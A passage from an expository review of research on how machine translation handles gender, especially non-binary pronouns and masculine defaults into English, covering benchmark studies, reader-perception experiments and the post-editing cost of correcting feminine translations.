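Spanish is different because it has *él* ("he") and *ella* ("she"), so a writer who uses *elle* has chosen not to use either. In a guide to inclusive Spanish, CRLA (2025), a legal aid organisation in California, recommends *elle* and the ending *-e* for a non-binary person, for someone whose gender the writer doesn't want to assume, and for mixed groups. English "they" covers all three cases, so it is a good translation. A system that handles many languages might still translate *elle* as "she", because that is what the word means in French.

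Researchers have mostly tested the translation of such forms into languages other than English. In *Gender-inclusive language and machine translation*, Bove (2025) tested translation from Spanish into Italian. In *Neural machine translation and a queer perspective on gender bias*, Chagas López, Hilß and Müller tested translation from French into German. There seems to be no published test of translating Spanish *elle* into English.

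### A survey of 19 non-binary people

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people familiar with AI. Most were researchers, software engineers or students. All but two were white, and 12 lived in the United States. Sixteen used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe"; six used more than one set of pronouns.

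The respondents tried out software that finds names in a text, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and Google Translate. For each, Dev and colleagues asked them whether they could see or think of cases with an undesirable outcome for non-binary people. Seventeen said yes for translation, and sixteen said yes for each of the other two.

Many respondents described translations that leave out non-binary people by choosing "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. They also reported that Swedish *hen* and Finnish *hän* often become "him" or "her" in English. In one example, which also involved sexual orientation, Google Translate began its translation of the French sentence *Elle et sa femme se sont mariées hier* ("She and her wife got married ...") with "she and his wife". French *sa* can mean "his" or "her", and the system seems to have treated the wife's spouse as a man, although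 the sentence begins with "she".

Other answers concerned practical consequences. A doctor who relies on a translation with masculine terms might not ask a non-binary patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. Mistranslated evidence might lead to a refused visa or a wrongful conviction. On a scale from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives), 11 of the 17 people who rated the representational harm of translation gave it 4 or 5, as did 8 of the 15 who rated its allocational harm.

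These answers show what harms informed people worry about, but not how often those harms happen. Dev and colleagues asked about harms that could occur, so the answers mix experienced harms with imagined ones, and nobody reported a count of wrong pronouns. The researchers intended this small sample mainly as a trial of their questions.

The survey's respondents narrowly ranked translation first among the three technologies for potential harm. Eight people called its representational harm the most severe, compared with six for the software that interprets pronouns. For allocational harm, the lead was seven to six. Later papers have cited this narrow result as showing that translation has the most potential for harm of the three.

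### Danish *hen* into English

Danish has *han* ("he"), *hun* ("she") and a newer neutral pronoun, *hen*. For *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) put the three pronouns into Danish versions of their test sentences and translated the sentences into English with Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL. None of the systems ever translated *hen* as "they", and in about 72% of cases it became "he".

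The test had 48 Danish sentences, 16 for each pronoun. The three systems therefore produced 48 translations of *hen*, about 35 of which used "he". Some sentences called the person Liam or Olivia, which may have influenced the pronoun, so the exact percentage is not very informative. But it is striking that none of the 48 used "they", the obvious translation of *hen*.

Translations were grammatical 71% of the time for the neutral pronoun *hen* and 75% of the time for *han* and *hun*. The neutral pronoun therefore disappeared without making the English noticeably worse, and an English reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

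The English text that systems learn from may be part of the reason. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in English Wikipedia and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they", though many uses of "they" were plural. "Xe" appeared about 4,500 times, mostly as the name of an organisation.

They also tested BERT, an older language model, on passages such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", followed by a sentence with a missing pronoun. BERT supplied "he" after "his" 86% of the time, "she" after "her" 79% of the time, and "they" after "their" only 52% of the time. It never supplied "xe" or "ze". The published template puts "they" at a slight disadvantage because the next word is "was", which doesn't agree with it. "Xe" and "ze" do fit that verb, so the wording doesn't explain why BERT never supplied them.

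### Neopronouns out of English

Lauscher and colleagues mostly tested translation in the other direction, from English into Danish, Persian, French, German and Italian. They used the same three commercial systems, except that DeepL did not offer Persian. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy, 2022) had already argued that English pronouns are no longer a short, fixed list. The test therefore included "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", and rarer types based on a noun ("vam", from "vampire"), an emoji and the number 0.

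Native speakers judged the translations of 164 English sentences. They found several kinds of error:

- **A gendered pronoun.** When a system translated "xe" or "ey" instead of copying it, the result was a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.
- **A misread word.** "Olivia found eir ring" became German *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a type of ring.
- **Damage to the rest of the sentence.** Only half of the Italian translations were grammatical when the English had "they".

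The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in about 58% of cases, and the emoji and number pronouns even more often. Lauscher and colleagues don't automatically count this as an error, because some people may want their pronoun to stay the same in every language. But once the judges took the pronoun into account, the share of translations that kept the meaning was up to 47 percentage points lower than for "he" and "she".

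Systems translated "they" better than the neopronouns. When they translated it with an existing singular pronoun in the target language, that pronoun was neutral in 65% of cases. This figure excludes Persian, where every such pronoun is neutral, and translations that made "they" plural.

### What users wanted

Lauscher and colleagues also asked people how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. They recruited through groups such as Queer in AI and Transgender Network Switzerland in the summer of 2022. The paper reports 44 participants in one place and 49 in another. Their native languages included German, English, Danish and Italian.

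Participants could choose one or more of four policies: avoid pronouns, copy the original pronoun, use a target-language pronoun that matches the person's identity, or list several pronouns. The matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus, and many participants preferred to avoid gender altogether.

German speakers who translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" handled "they" in different ways. Some repeated Liam's name or wrote *die Person* ("the person"), one rearranged the sentence so that it needed no pronoun, and one used the neopronoun *dey*. All of these translations are reasonable, but a program that accepted only one would mark the others wrong.

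Some participants gave only a gendered pronoun in their native language, such as German *er* ("he"), but used "they" in English. Translating *er* as "he" for such a person is faithful to the German but produces the wrong English pronoun. A system cannot learn the right one from German sentences, however many it is trained on. Lauscher and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose how a system treats pronouns where possible, and otherwise avoiding gendered guesses.

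The survey is stronger evidence for offering a choice than for any particular default. The sample is small, and people who answer through advocacy and research groups may have thought about pronouns more than most. The survey's questions were also about translation out of the participant's native language, which for many was not English.

### Singular "they" as a plural

A system translating singular "they" first has to recognise that it refers to one person. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested this with 2,418 pairs of English and French sentences about 62 occupations. Each sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive French versions use the neopronoun *iel* and forms such as *infirmier.ière* ("nurse"), which combine the masculine and feminine endings.

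The researchers had four open language models translate the English sentences into French. They first gave a plain instruction to translate, then added two more, one telling the model that it was unbiased and LGBTQA+ friendly and one listing inclusive French forms. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences were translated with an inclusive form.

| Model | Plain instruction | Both additions |
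|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 86 |

The best result, 86 of 806, is about 11%. This somewhat understates the models' performance, because five of the 13 sentences for each occupation give no clue to gender in English, as in "An engineer works at an industrial site". Those 310 sentences gave the model no particular reason to choose an inclusive form over *un ingénieur* or *une ingénieure*. If all 86 successes were among the other 496, the rate would be 17%, which is still low.

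In the instruction about inclusive French forms, Jourdan and colleagues also told the models to use these forms only on explicit request and otherwise to use the masculine or feminine. They added this restriction because the models had begun to make every sentence neutral. So the models could produce inclusive French but couldn't identify which English sentences required it.

Jourdan and colleagues examined what the models wrote instead of *iel* when translating 246 sentences with the word "they". With the plain instruction, Gemma 2 mostly used a plural, usually the masculine *ils*, which turns one non-binary nurse into a grammatically masculine group. With the extra instructions, nearly half of its translations were still plural, and the other models often did worse. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the English sentences can be read as plural, but not enough to explain the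 result.

Human translators also mistranslate singular "they". Training for Translators (2019) describes a local organisation's English and Spanish form that asked clients for their pronouns. The Spanish for "they" was *ellos/ellas*, the masculine and feminine plurals, when the gender-neutral singular *elle* would have been the natural choice.

The French results don't show whether these models would write "they" when translating into English. Interpreting "they" correctly is a different task from choosing to write it, and gender-neutral English doesn't require unfamiliar word endings. But the results do suggest that models have learned singular "they" poorly, which could plausibly affect both tasks.

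### Newer work on neutral translation

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) examined 21 systems that translated English into Icelandic, Czech or Spanish. The test compares sentences that differ only in the pronoun. For example, "I think I'm stubborn" is followed by "he said", "she said" or "they said". The adjective has to agree with the speaker's gender in all three target languages, although neutral alternatives often exist, such as Spanish *fuerte* ("strong"), which has one form for all genders.

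Most systems switched to the masculine when the English had "they". Only five combinations of system and language produced clearly more neutral translations. The largest increase was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%, but all of it came from adjectives with an optional ending in brackets, which show the masculine and feminine forms together and still leave out non-binary people. The other four increases were only 7 or 8 percentage points. When the English used "I" or "you", which leave gender open, no system became noticeably more neutral.

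In a few informal trials, ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 produced masculine translations by default. They produced a masculine and a feminine version when asked to consider gender, and gender-neutral wording only after a reminder that gender is not binary.

Non-binary people may want a translation to make them visible as well as avoid misgendering them. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) distinguishes neutral wording, which avoids misgendering by leaving gender out, from new pronouns and endings, such as *elle*, which make a non-binary person visible. English "they" can do both, but a translation that avoids pronouns altogether only avoids misgendering.

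Most of this research, too, is on translation from English. Piergentili's doctoral thesis presents three sets of test sentences for translation from English into Italian, German, Spanish and Greek. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024) uses singular "they" throughout, but the target language is Chinese.

### Why the major tests leave non-binary people out

MiTTenS contains no passages about non-binary people, and Robinson and colleagues warn against using it to measure harm to this group. They explain that languages express non-binary gender in complex ways and that the cultural norms are "varied and contested". A good test would therefore need experts on each language and the participation of non-binary people. Sunipa Dev, who led the 2021 survey, also co-wrote MiTTenS, so the omission is not due to a lack of awareness.

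Translate-with-Care includes neutral answers, but Zahraei and Emami chose "one" over "they" and neopronouns. Their reasons are that readers may take "they" as plural, that many languages have no widely recognised neopronouns, and that Turkish *onlar* ("they") is strictly plural. The point about Turkish would matter for translation into Turkish, but the test's output is English, where singular "they" is well established. Because the test accepts "one" as the neutral answer, it counts "they" as an error, although 16 of Dev's 19 respondents use that pronoun.

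A program can find "he" and "she" with a simple search, but for "they" it also has to work out whether the word means one person or several. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) points out that this takes more than swapping pronouns.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), a study of translation from English into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, also uses only "he" and "she" and acknowledges that this leaves out "they" and neopronouns.

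The main objection to leaving non-binary people out of an evaluation is that harm to them goes unmeasured. If a new version of a system became worse at using "they" for a non-binary person, its MiTTenS score would not change, and a developer who relied on that score would have no reason to reject the new version. Results for women can't substitute for results for non-binary people. Dev and colleagues argue that the biases differ in kind, because non-binary people are largely missing from the training text, while much of the bias against women consists of stereotypes about jobs.

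Disagreement over gender-neutral forms is a good reason for caution when testing translation out of English. French alone has *iel*, *al* and *ul*, along with several ways of writing inclusive endings, and a test that accepted only one of them would be unfair to both systems and users. This argument is weaker for translation into English, because few people who accept *hen* as a pronoun would defend "he" as its translation. The small Danish test shows that researchers can measure such errors without settling every dispute about gender in 26 languages.

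A larger test would still need care, because a person's gender doesn't determine their pronoun. Five of Dev's respondents used "she", so a translation that uses "she" for a non-binary person isn't necessarily wrong. The source text would have to make the pronoun clear, as *hen* and *elle* do. Non-binary speakers of each language could write the passages, which would also provide the participation that Robinson and colleagues ask for.

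### "Misgendering" or "gender mistranslation"

Robinson and colleagues switched from the term "misgendering" to "gender mistranslation" because "misgendering" matters most to people with trans or non-binary identities. They still think "misgendering" may be an appropriate word for the errors they test.

Dev and colleagues do not limit "misgendering" to those groups, so by their definition a translation that calls Marie Curie "he" misgenders her. The two terms overlap, but each covers some cases the other does not.

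| Case | Gender mistranslation? | Misgendering, in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| *Una buena médica*, about a real woman, becomes "he" | Yes | Yes |
| The same words, about an invented woman in a test, become "he" | Yes | No real person is affected |
| Turkish *o*, about a woman, becomes "he" | No | Yes |
| German *er* becomes "he" for someone who uses "they" in English | No | Yes |

The term "gender mistranslation" has the advantage that researchers can apply it by comparing two texts, without knowing anything about the person. It also avoids implying that a test limited to "he" and "she" has measured harm to non-binary people. Lauscher and colleagues are similarly cautious in calling the translation of "them" as German *ihm* only "potential misgendering", since the guard in their sentence is fictional.

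The argument for "misgendering" is that it describes what happens to a person. Someone given the wrong pronoun in an English translation has the same complaint whether the system failed to use a clue to their gender or had none. Counting only mistranslations would leave out everyone in the last two rows of the table, including most people written about in a genderless language. "Gender mistranslation" is the more accurate term for test results, but a study of the people affected needs the broader term, "misgendering".

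## What readers take from a translation that says "he"

In their 2021 review, Savoldi and colleagues describe how a wrong pronoun could affect people who read only the translation. The reader sees "he", pictures a man, and doesn't suspect a mistake because the English is fluent. Over the years, many such translations reinforce prejudices, such as the belief that only men are qualified for senior jobs. That would be a large-scale representational harm, but it depends on each of the earlier steps happening. The evidence for each step comes from a different kind of experiment.

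A reader of Schiebinger's machine-translated interviews would have been misled about her gender, because "he said" in a newspaper profile clearly refers to a man. But translations also contain sentences about nobody in particular, such as "A good doctor listens to his patients", where a Turkish original would show no gender. This generic "he" is supposed to stand for anyone. Readers may not take it that way, and psychologists have tested this in English since the 1970s.

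### What readers picture when they read generic "he"

In *Generic pronouns and sexist language*, Gastil (1990) had 93 students at a university in the US Midwest read 12 sentences aloud and describe the images that came to mind. "He" produced more images of men than "he/she" or "they". Both women and men understood "they" as generic, but the men seemed to understand "he/she" in much the same way as "he".

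*What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024) reviews 32 studies of "they", some of which also tested "he". The table shows how often people came up with a female character or image in three of these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | "He" | "They" | "He or she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde (1984), first | 310 US schoolchildren and students | Make up a story | 12% | 18% | 42% |
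| Hyde (1984), second | 132 US schoolchildren | Make up a story | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Khosroshahi (1989) | 55 Harvard students | Sketch what comes to mind | 19% | 26% | 34% |

"He" came last each time, but usually not far behind "they". The differences between the two were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.17 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two percentages on which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Khosroshahi's difference was not statistically significant. The results for "he or she" are inconsistent. Its advantage over "he" was 0.70 in Hyde's first experiment and almost nothing in the second.

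Other studies in the review add to the uncertainty. Moulton and colleagues (1978) had 490 students write stories. When the prompt used "their", 46% of the characters were female. A study of 60 students found no significant difference between "his", "his or her" and "their".

*A review and synthesis of research on comprehension of the masculine* combines the results of many English experiments. Both children and adults were more likely to understand masculine forms as referring to males than in any other way. The combined result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), though that figure doesn't measure the size of the effect. Women and girls were more likely than men and boys to read the forms generically. At least 10% of the adults tested couldn't satisfactorily explain the rule that "he" may refer to anyone.

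The synthesis also found that people tend to think of males whatever the wording. In *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, Lindquist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018) gave 411 people in the United States a description of someone applying for a job as an estate agent, then asked them to pick the applicant from photos of two women and two men. When the description used only "the applicant", 62.1% picked a man. With singular "they", 68.4% did. Only "he or she" and the neopronoun "ze" showed no male bias.

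The experiment had no version with "he", but it helps show how much difference "he" could make. If two thirds of readers picture a man when they read "they", writing "he" instead can change the picture only for the remaining third. But "he" also makes the person's gender appear to all readers as a fact rather than a guess. A later sentence or a photograph can still correct a reader who pictured a man after reading "they", without contradicting the text.

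Readers may also have changed since these experiments. In a 2019 study that Batista da Costa reviews, 123 people matched descriptions of scholarship applicants to photos and read "they" as neutral. The researchers suggest their participants may have been younger and more progressive than those in earlier studies. Most of the research comparing "they" with "he" is over 30 years old, from a time when "he" was more commonly used for people in general.

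The rest of the text can affect whether readers take "they" as plural. Arnold, Mayo and Dong (2021) gave 150 people short stories about a character called Alex, and found that more of them understood "they" as one person if the story had introduced Alex's pronouns. A translation from Finnish normally wouldn't introduce a character's pronouns, because *hän* doesn't require it.

### Masculine forms in other languages

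Evidence from other languages often appears alongside these English results, but much of it concerns nouns. *Can grammar be sexist?* (Jarrett, 2008) reports on research by Pascal Gygax and colleagues into French and German, where the masculine plural of a word such as "footballers" can also refer to mixed groups. That research is mainly relevant to translation out of English.

Dutch *zijn* ("his") is closer to the English case. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (Redl, Frank and colleagues, 2021) reports an eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, using sentences such as "Everyone was putting on his shoes". Only the men showed a male bias, and only where the context had no gender stereotype. A second experiment, in which 80 people judged the sentences, found no bias. Generic pronouns may therefore have a weaker effect than the older English studies suggest, at least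 in a sentence that begins with "everyone".

### Trust in fluent translations

A reader who doubted the pronoun might look for other evidence of the person's gender. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested what makes readers doubt a translation. They showed 89 people in the United States five English machine translations of news text. Participants rated their trust in each one, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again.

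Everyone received five translations, all of them good except the fourth, which varied by group. For the fourth, 29 people received a good translation, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a misleading one, written in fluent English but with the wrong meaning. After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, then recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the control group.

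Seeing the correct human translation did not lower participants' trust in the misleading one, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards. Martindale and Carpuat didn't check whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may not have noticed the difference. The study was a small pilot with only one misleading example, so a different example could have given a different result.

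*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured what people did as well as how they felt. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, and for each one chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes rather than the decorated floor.

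People with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, while those with good Spanish did not. No kind of error significantly affected how confident people felt about their choices. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither. This last group had only 63 people, divided among three kinds of error, which may have been too few to detect a small effect.

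Xiao and colleagues think these visitors relied on the translations because they had no way to check them and nothing else to use, not because they were especially sure the translations were right. The same is probably true of most people who read a translated web page. But the museum visitors learned after each choice whether it was correct, and those misled by an error were then slightly less willing to use the system again than those who had seen harmless errors in meaning (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). Someone who reads "he" in a translated article gets no such feedback.

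Neither study was designed to test gender errors, but these readers would probably accept "He is a good doctor" even if the doctor were a woman. Readers may notice the mistake if there is a photograph, or if they already know the person is a woman, as many do with Marie Curie. The risk is greater with a stranger whose name, such as Beyza, most English readers can't recognize as a woman's.

### Belonging and motivation

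Some readers may also take masculine wording as a sign that they are unwelcome. In *When He Doesn’t Mean You* (Stout and Dasgupta, 2011), students imagined applying for a job. Some read a description that used "he", "him" and "guys" for employees, and others read one that used "he or she" and neutral words. Women who read the masculine version expected to feel more excluded at work, were less motivated and identified less with the job. Men also found the wording sexist, but it didn't make them expect exclusion.

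In a second experiment, a male interviewer described the job aloud. Women's expected sense of belonging averaged 4.78 out of 7 with masculine wording and 5.60 with "he or she". Neutral wording had the same effect as "he or she", which suggests that the masculine wording lowered their sense of belonging. In a third experiment, women were secretly filmed during the interview. Their facial expressions and other reactions became more negative as the interviewer kept using masculine terms.

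These experiments were small. The first had only about 46 women per group, and Rosenberger and Claypool (2023), in *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women’s anticipated ostracism*, calculated that they would need 86 per group to detect its smallest effect reliably. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, repeated the first experiment with 176 women, and got the same results. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7. Cohen's *d* is the difference between averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large.

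| Measure | "He" | "He or she" | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exclusion at work | 5.08 | 3.34 | 1.16 |
| Wording favoured men | 6.15 | 3.89 | 2.02 |
| Motivation | 3.63 | 4.65 | −0.73 |
| Identification with the job | 3.31 | 4.71 | −1.13 |

The largest effect is the least surprising because it mainly shows that women noticed the masculine words. The other three are large for a change of a few words. Rosenberger and Claypool acknowledge that some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly, because generic "he" is now unusual in writing. The filmed reactions in the earlier study are some evidence against this explanation, since expressions are harder to fake than ratings. But the participants were mostly white American students considering an imaginary job, and nobody measured whether women would have withdrawn an application.

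The closest practical equivalent is a job advertisement translated from Turkish into English. If the system uses "he" for the successful candidate throughout, a woman reading it sees much the same text as the women in these experiments. Her reaction may depend on whether she knows that software translated it. In an exploratory analysis, Rosenberger and Claypool found that women who considered the description more sexist also expected more exclusion, and those who expected more exclusion were less motivated. Although this is untested, a woman who blames the software for "he" might not think the employer sexist, so the wording might discourage her less than it would discourage a woman who doesn't realise the advertisement is a translation.

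The effect on non-binary readers is also unknown. Rosenberger and Claypool say that "he or she", the inclusive wording in their study, might make non-binary people feel excluded too, and they recommend testing this.

### Attitudes to women and LGBT people

*Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (Tavits and Pérez, 2019) reports three large survey experiments in Sweden, where *hen* is an established neutral pronoun. People who used gender-neutral pronouns were less quick to think of men and expressed more positive attitudes towards women and LGBT people in public life.

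The Swedish research on the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* is the most direct evidence that pronouns can influence attitudes, but its conditions differ from those of translation into English. The effect came from using a neutral pronoun, whereas someone reading a translation only sees the pronoun the software chose. Swedish readers also know *hen* as a deliberately neutral word that went through a long public debate, and English "they" has no such history for most people.

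In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, Pérez and Tavits (2019) studied 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian, which is genderless, and Russian, which has grammatical gender. They found that language affected attitudes to gender equality, but that the effect seemed to weaken when people were reminded of social norms. If so, a reader who thinks about what is fair to women may be less influenced by the wording. Estonian and Russian differ in far more than one pronoun, so the size of the effect can't be applied to a choice between "he" and "they".

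### From the experiments to translated text

None of these experiments gave people a machine translation and varied its pronouns, so it is an inference that translations change what readers believe. The inference is fairly safe when the text is about a specific person, because readers understand "he" as a man and people who don't know the source language tend to rely on fluent translations. If a translated profile calls an unfamiliar woman "he", a reader will probably believe she is a man unless something else in the profile shows otherwise.

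The inference is much weaker for beliefs about who does which jobs. The experiments on imagery and belonging measured reactions during or just after reading, usually to a short text. They can't show whether, or how much, ten years of reading "he" in translations changes a reader's idea of doctors. Most English speakers probably read far more text originally written in English than machine-translated text, and they also learn about doctors from the ones they meet.

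Stereotyping is another reason to expect modest effects, because many translations match what readers would have assumed anyway. A reader who already thinks of engineers as men learns nothing new from another "he". But if an article is about a woman engineer and the translation calls her "he", the reader misses evidence against the stereotype that might have changed their mind. Experiments that compare "he" with "they" don't measure this loss. Measuring it would require comparing readers who learn that the engineer is a woman with readers who don't.

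A suitable experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take Spanish profiles of women in various jobs, translate them into English with either "she" or "he", and ask readers about each person straight away. After the readers had seen many profiles over a few weeks, the researchers could ask them how many women they think do each job. The first set of answers would show how often readers are misled about an individual, and the second would show whether those mistakes change their view of the occupation.

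## What correcting and preventing the error costs authors

A woman whose translated biography calls her "he" has to correct it herself, pay somebody else to do it, or leave it as it is. In *What the Harm?*, a 2024 experiment, Savoldi and colleagues measured how much work the correction takes in post-editing, the correction of machine-translated text by hand. They describe the experiment as the first of its kind, and it covers only translation out of English.

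### The post-editing experiment

The 88 participants, 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students with good English, corrected Google Translate's output from English into their native Italian, Spanish or German. Savoldi and colleagues relied mainly on professionals because others might overlook gendered words that needed changing.

For each sample of 250 English sentences, participants edited translations to produce 250 feminine and 250 masculine versions. In most samples, both versions of a sentence started from the same translation. For "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor", one person made the translation feminine and another made it masculine. Nobody edited the same sentence twice, because the second attempt would have been quicker. Each participant worked on about 30 sentences, half in each gender, without knowing the purpose of the study. They were told to make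 only essential corrections.

One set of sentences, from Wikipedia biographies, left gender open. A second set had first-person sentences from TED talks, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself". Each sentence in the third set stated the person's gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", and had a matching version with "he". The feminine and masculine editing of this set therefore started from different translations.

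Savoldi and colleagues recorded the editing time and calculated the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which is the number of words an editor inserts, deletes, replaces or moves for every 100 words of the corrected text. Changing *Es un buen médico* to *Es una buena médica* replaces three words out of four, so its HTER is 75. A longer sentence with the same three changes would have a lower rate.

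The table gives Savoldi and colleagues' results for each sample of 250 sentences, with the feminine figure first. Times are totals for all the editors, in hours and minutes.

| Sample | Editing time | HTER | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.17 / 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, first-person talks | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.07 / 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, gender open | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.51 / 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
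| Spanish, gender open | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.88 / 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
| German, gender open | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.62 / 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, gender open, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.18 / 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| **Average** | **2:27 / 1:08** | **12.74 / 3.98** | **221 / 64** |

The paper gives 5.47 as the masculine HTER for German, the same as for the Italian sample above it. This must be a mistake, because the printed average of 3.98 requires a German figure of 2.54. The paper's statement that the German feminine rate was 515% higher also fits 2.54, not 5.47.

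On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about three times as much editing (12.74 / 3.98 = 3.2). The editing figure in the paper's summary is four times, which may come from averaging the six samples' separate ratios (3.9) rather than dividing the overall averages.

The gap between feminine and masculine versions was smallest when the English stated the person's gender. Even then, the feminine versions took 47 minutes longer, and editors changed 142 of them, compared with 83 masculine ones.

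### Reading the time and edit figures

On the Italian sentences that left gender open, the feminine required about the same amount of extra work from students and professionals. The absolute difference in HTER was 11.4 edits per 100 words for students and 11.0 for professionals, and the extra time was 1:38 and 1:41. Savoldi and colleagues write that the gap was much wider for students, which is true in percentage terms. The feminine HTER was 636% higher for students and 202% higher for professionals. The percentages differ because students made fewer other corrections. They looked mainly at the gendered words and left an awkward Italian translation of "overseeing" that professionals fixed. The absolute difference is therefore a better estimate of what gender adds to the work.

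The feminine versions probably did not take twice as long to edit, because the sentences that editors left unchanged were counted as taking zero seconds. Someone still has to read those sentences to check them, and the masculine versions had many more of them (186 on average, against 29). If each check took ten seconds, the average would be 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine ones, or about one and a half times as long.

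According to the recorded times, the feminine version took an extra 19 seconds per sentence, or about three minutes for a ten-sentence biography. That is little time for one text, but it adds up for somebody who translates every article, application and web page she writes. The extra time per sentence would be lower in ordinary prose, because every sentence in the experiment referred to a person in a way that required gender in translation.

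Savoldi and colleagues tested only masculine and feminine forms. They left out neutral and new forms because some participants would have known them better than others, and the effort of writing unfamiliar language would have been mixed with the effort of correcting the system's output. The experiment therefore does not estimate the effort required of a non-binary person, who in these languages may have to correct both masculine and feminine forms.

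### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues estimated the difference in cost using the three Italian samples that professionals edited. These average 5,629 English words, with an HTER of 10.92 for the feminine versions and 4.60 for the masculine ones. The researchers assumed a full translation price of €0.09 per word, with post-editing charged at a fraction of that.

Some agencies set the fraction of the full price they charge by the amount of editing. In the published price scheme that Savoldi and colleagues used, the customer pays 35% of the full price if HTER is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The masculine text falls in the lower band and costs €177.30 at €0.0315 per word, while the feminine text falls in the higher band and costs €202.63 at €0.036 per word. The feminine text therefore costs €25.33, or 14%, more. (Both prices are for 5,629 words, a rounded average,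 so multiplying gives a cent more each time.)

Other agencies agree in advance on a price per word that doesn't depend on how much the translator changes. At 35% of the full price, both versions cost €177.30.

| Payment scheme | Feminine | Masculine | Who bears the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By amount of editing | €202.63 | €177.30 | Mostly the customer, who pays 14% more |
| By number of words | €177.30 | €177.30 | The translator, who does more work for the same fee |

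The 14% price gap depends heavily on the threshold at 10. In two of the three samples, the feminine HTER was about 8, so a customer ordering either one alone would have paid the same for both versions. An average of 9.9 instead of 10.92 would have removed the gap. The figure shows how a price gap can arise, but it doesn't estimate what women usually pay.

Paying by the amount of editing doesn't fully compensate the translator either. In these three samples, the recorded editing time averaged 2:43 for the feminine versions and 1:32 for the masculine ones, so the translator would work 78% longer for 14% more money. Savoldi and colleagues also point out that a translator on a fixed price might make fewer corrections than the text needs. The person described would then get a worse translation, although the experiment didn't test this.

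### Why automatic scores miss the cost

Developers rarely time people, so an automatic score that predicted the extra work would be convenient. Savoldi and colleagues calculated the difference in BLEU (similarity to a human translation) between the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence and compared it with the difference in editing. The correlation was −0.19 for the amount of editing (HTER) and −0.18 for editing time. A negative correlation is expected because a good translation has a high BLEU score and a low HTER, but −0.19 is weak. The BLEU gap accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the HTER gap.

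In the paper's results for separate samples, the correlation between BLEU and HTER was inconsistent, ranging from −0.44 for Spanish to +0.19 for German. COMET, a newer score from a trained model, barely reflected the problem. On the Italian sentences that left gender open, Google Translate's COMET score was 4% lower against feminine human translations than against masculine ones, while the feminine versions needed three times as much editing. The two figures are on different scales, but a developer who saw only the COMET gap would have little reason to suspect so much extra editing.

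### Correcting an English translation

The figures for time, editing and price can't be applied to translation into English, because English marks gender on fewer words and so needs fewer changes. Correcting "He is a good doctor" takes one replacement in five words, an HTER of 20, compared with 75 for the equivalent Spanish sentence. A longer text has more pronouns to correct, and replacing them all at once can introduce errors. "His" can become "her" or "hers", the pronouns for other men in the text would change too, and some verbs must change to agree with "they".

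A masculine default still leaves women and non-binary people with more to correct than men, but the size of the difference in English is unknown.

Noticing the error may be harder than fixing it. The participants in the experiment all corrected text in their native language and knew which gender to look for. But a Turkish speaker with little English who translates her biography may not know that "he" and "his" need checking, because Turkish uses the same third-person singular pronoun for everyone. Savoldi and colleagues expect the harm to be greater for people with a weaker command of either language, who may miss wrong references or need a dictionary to fix them.

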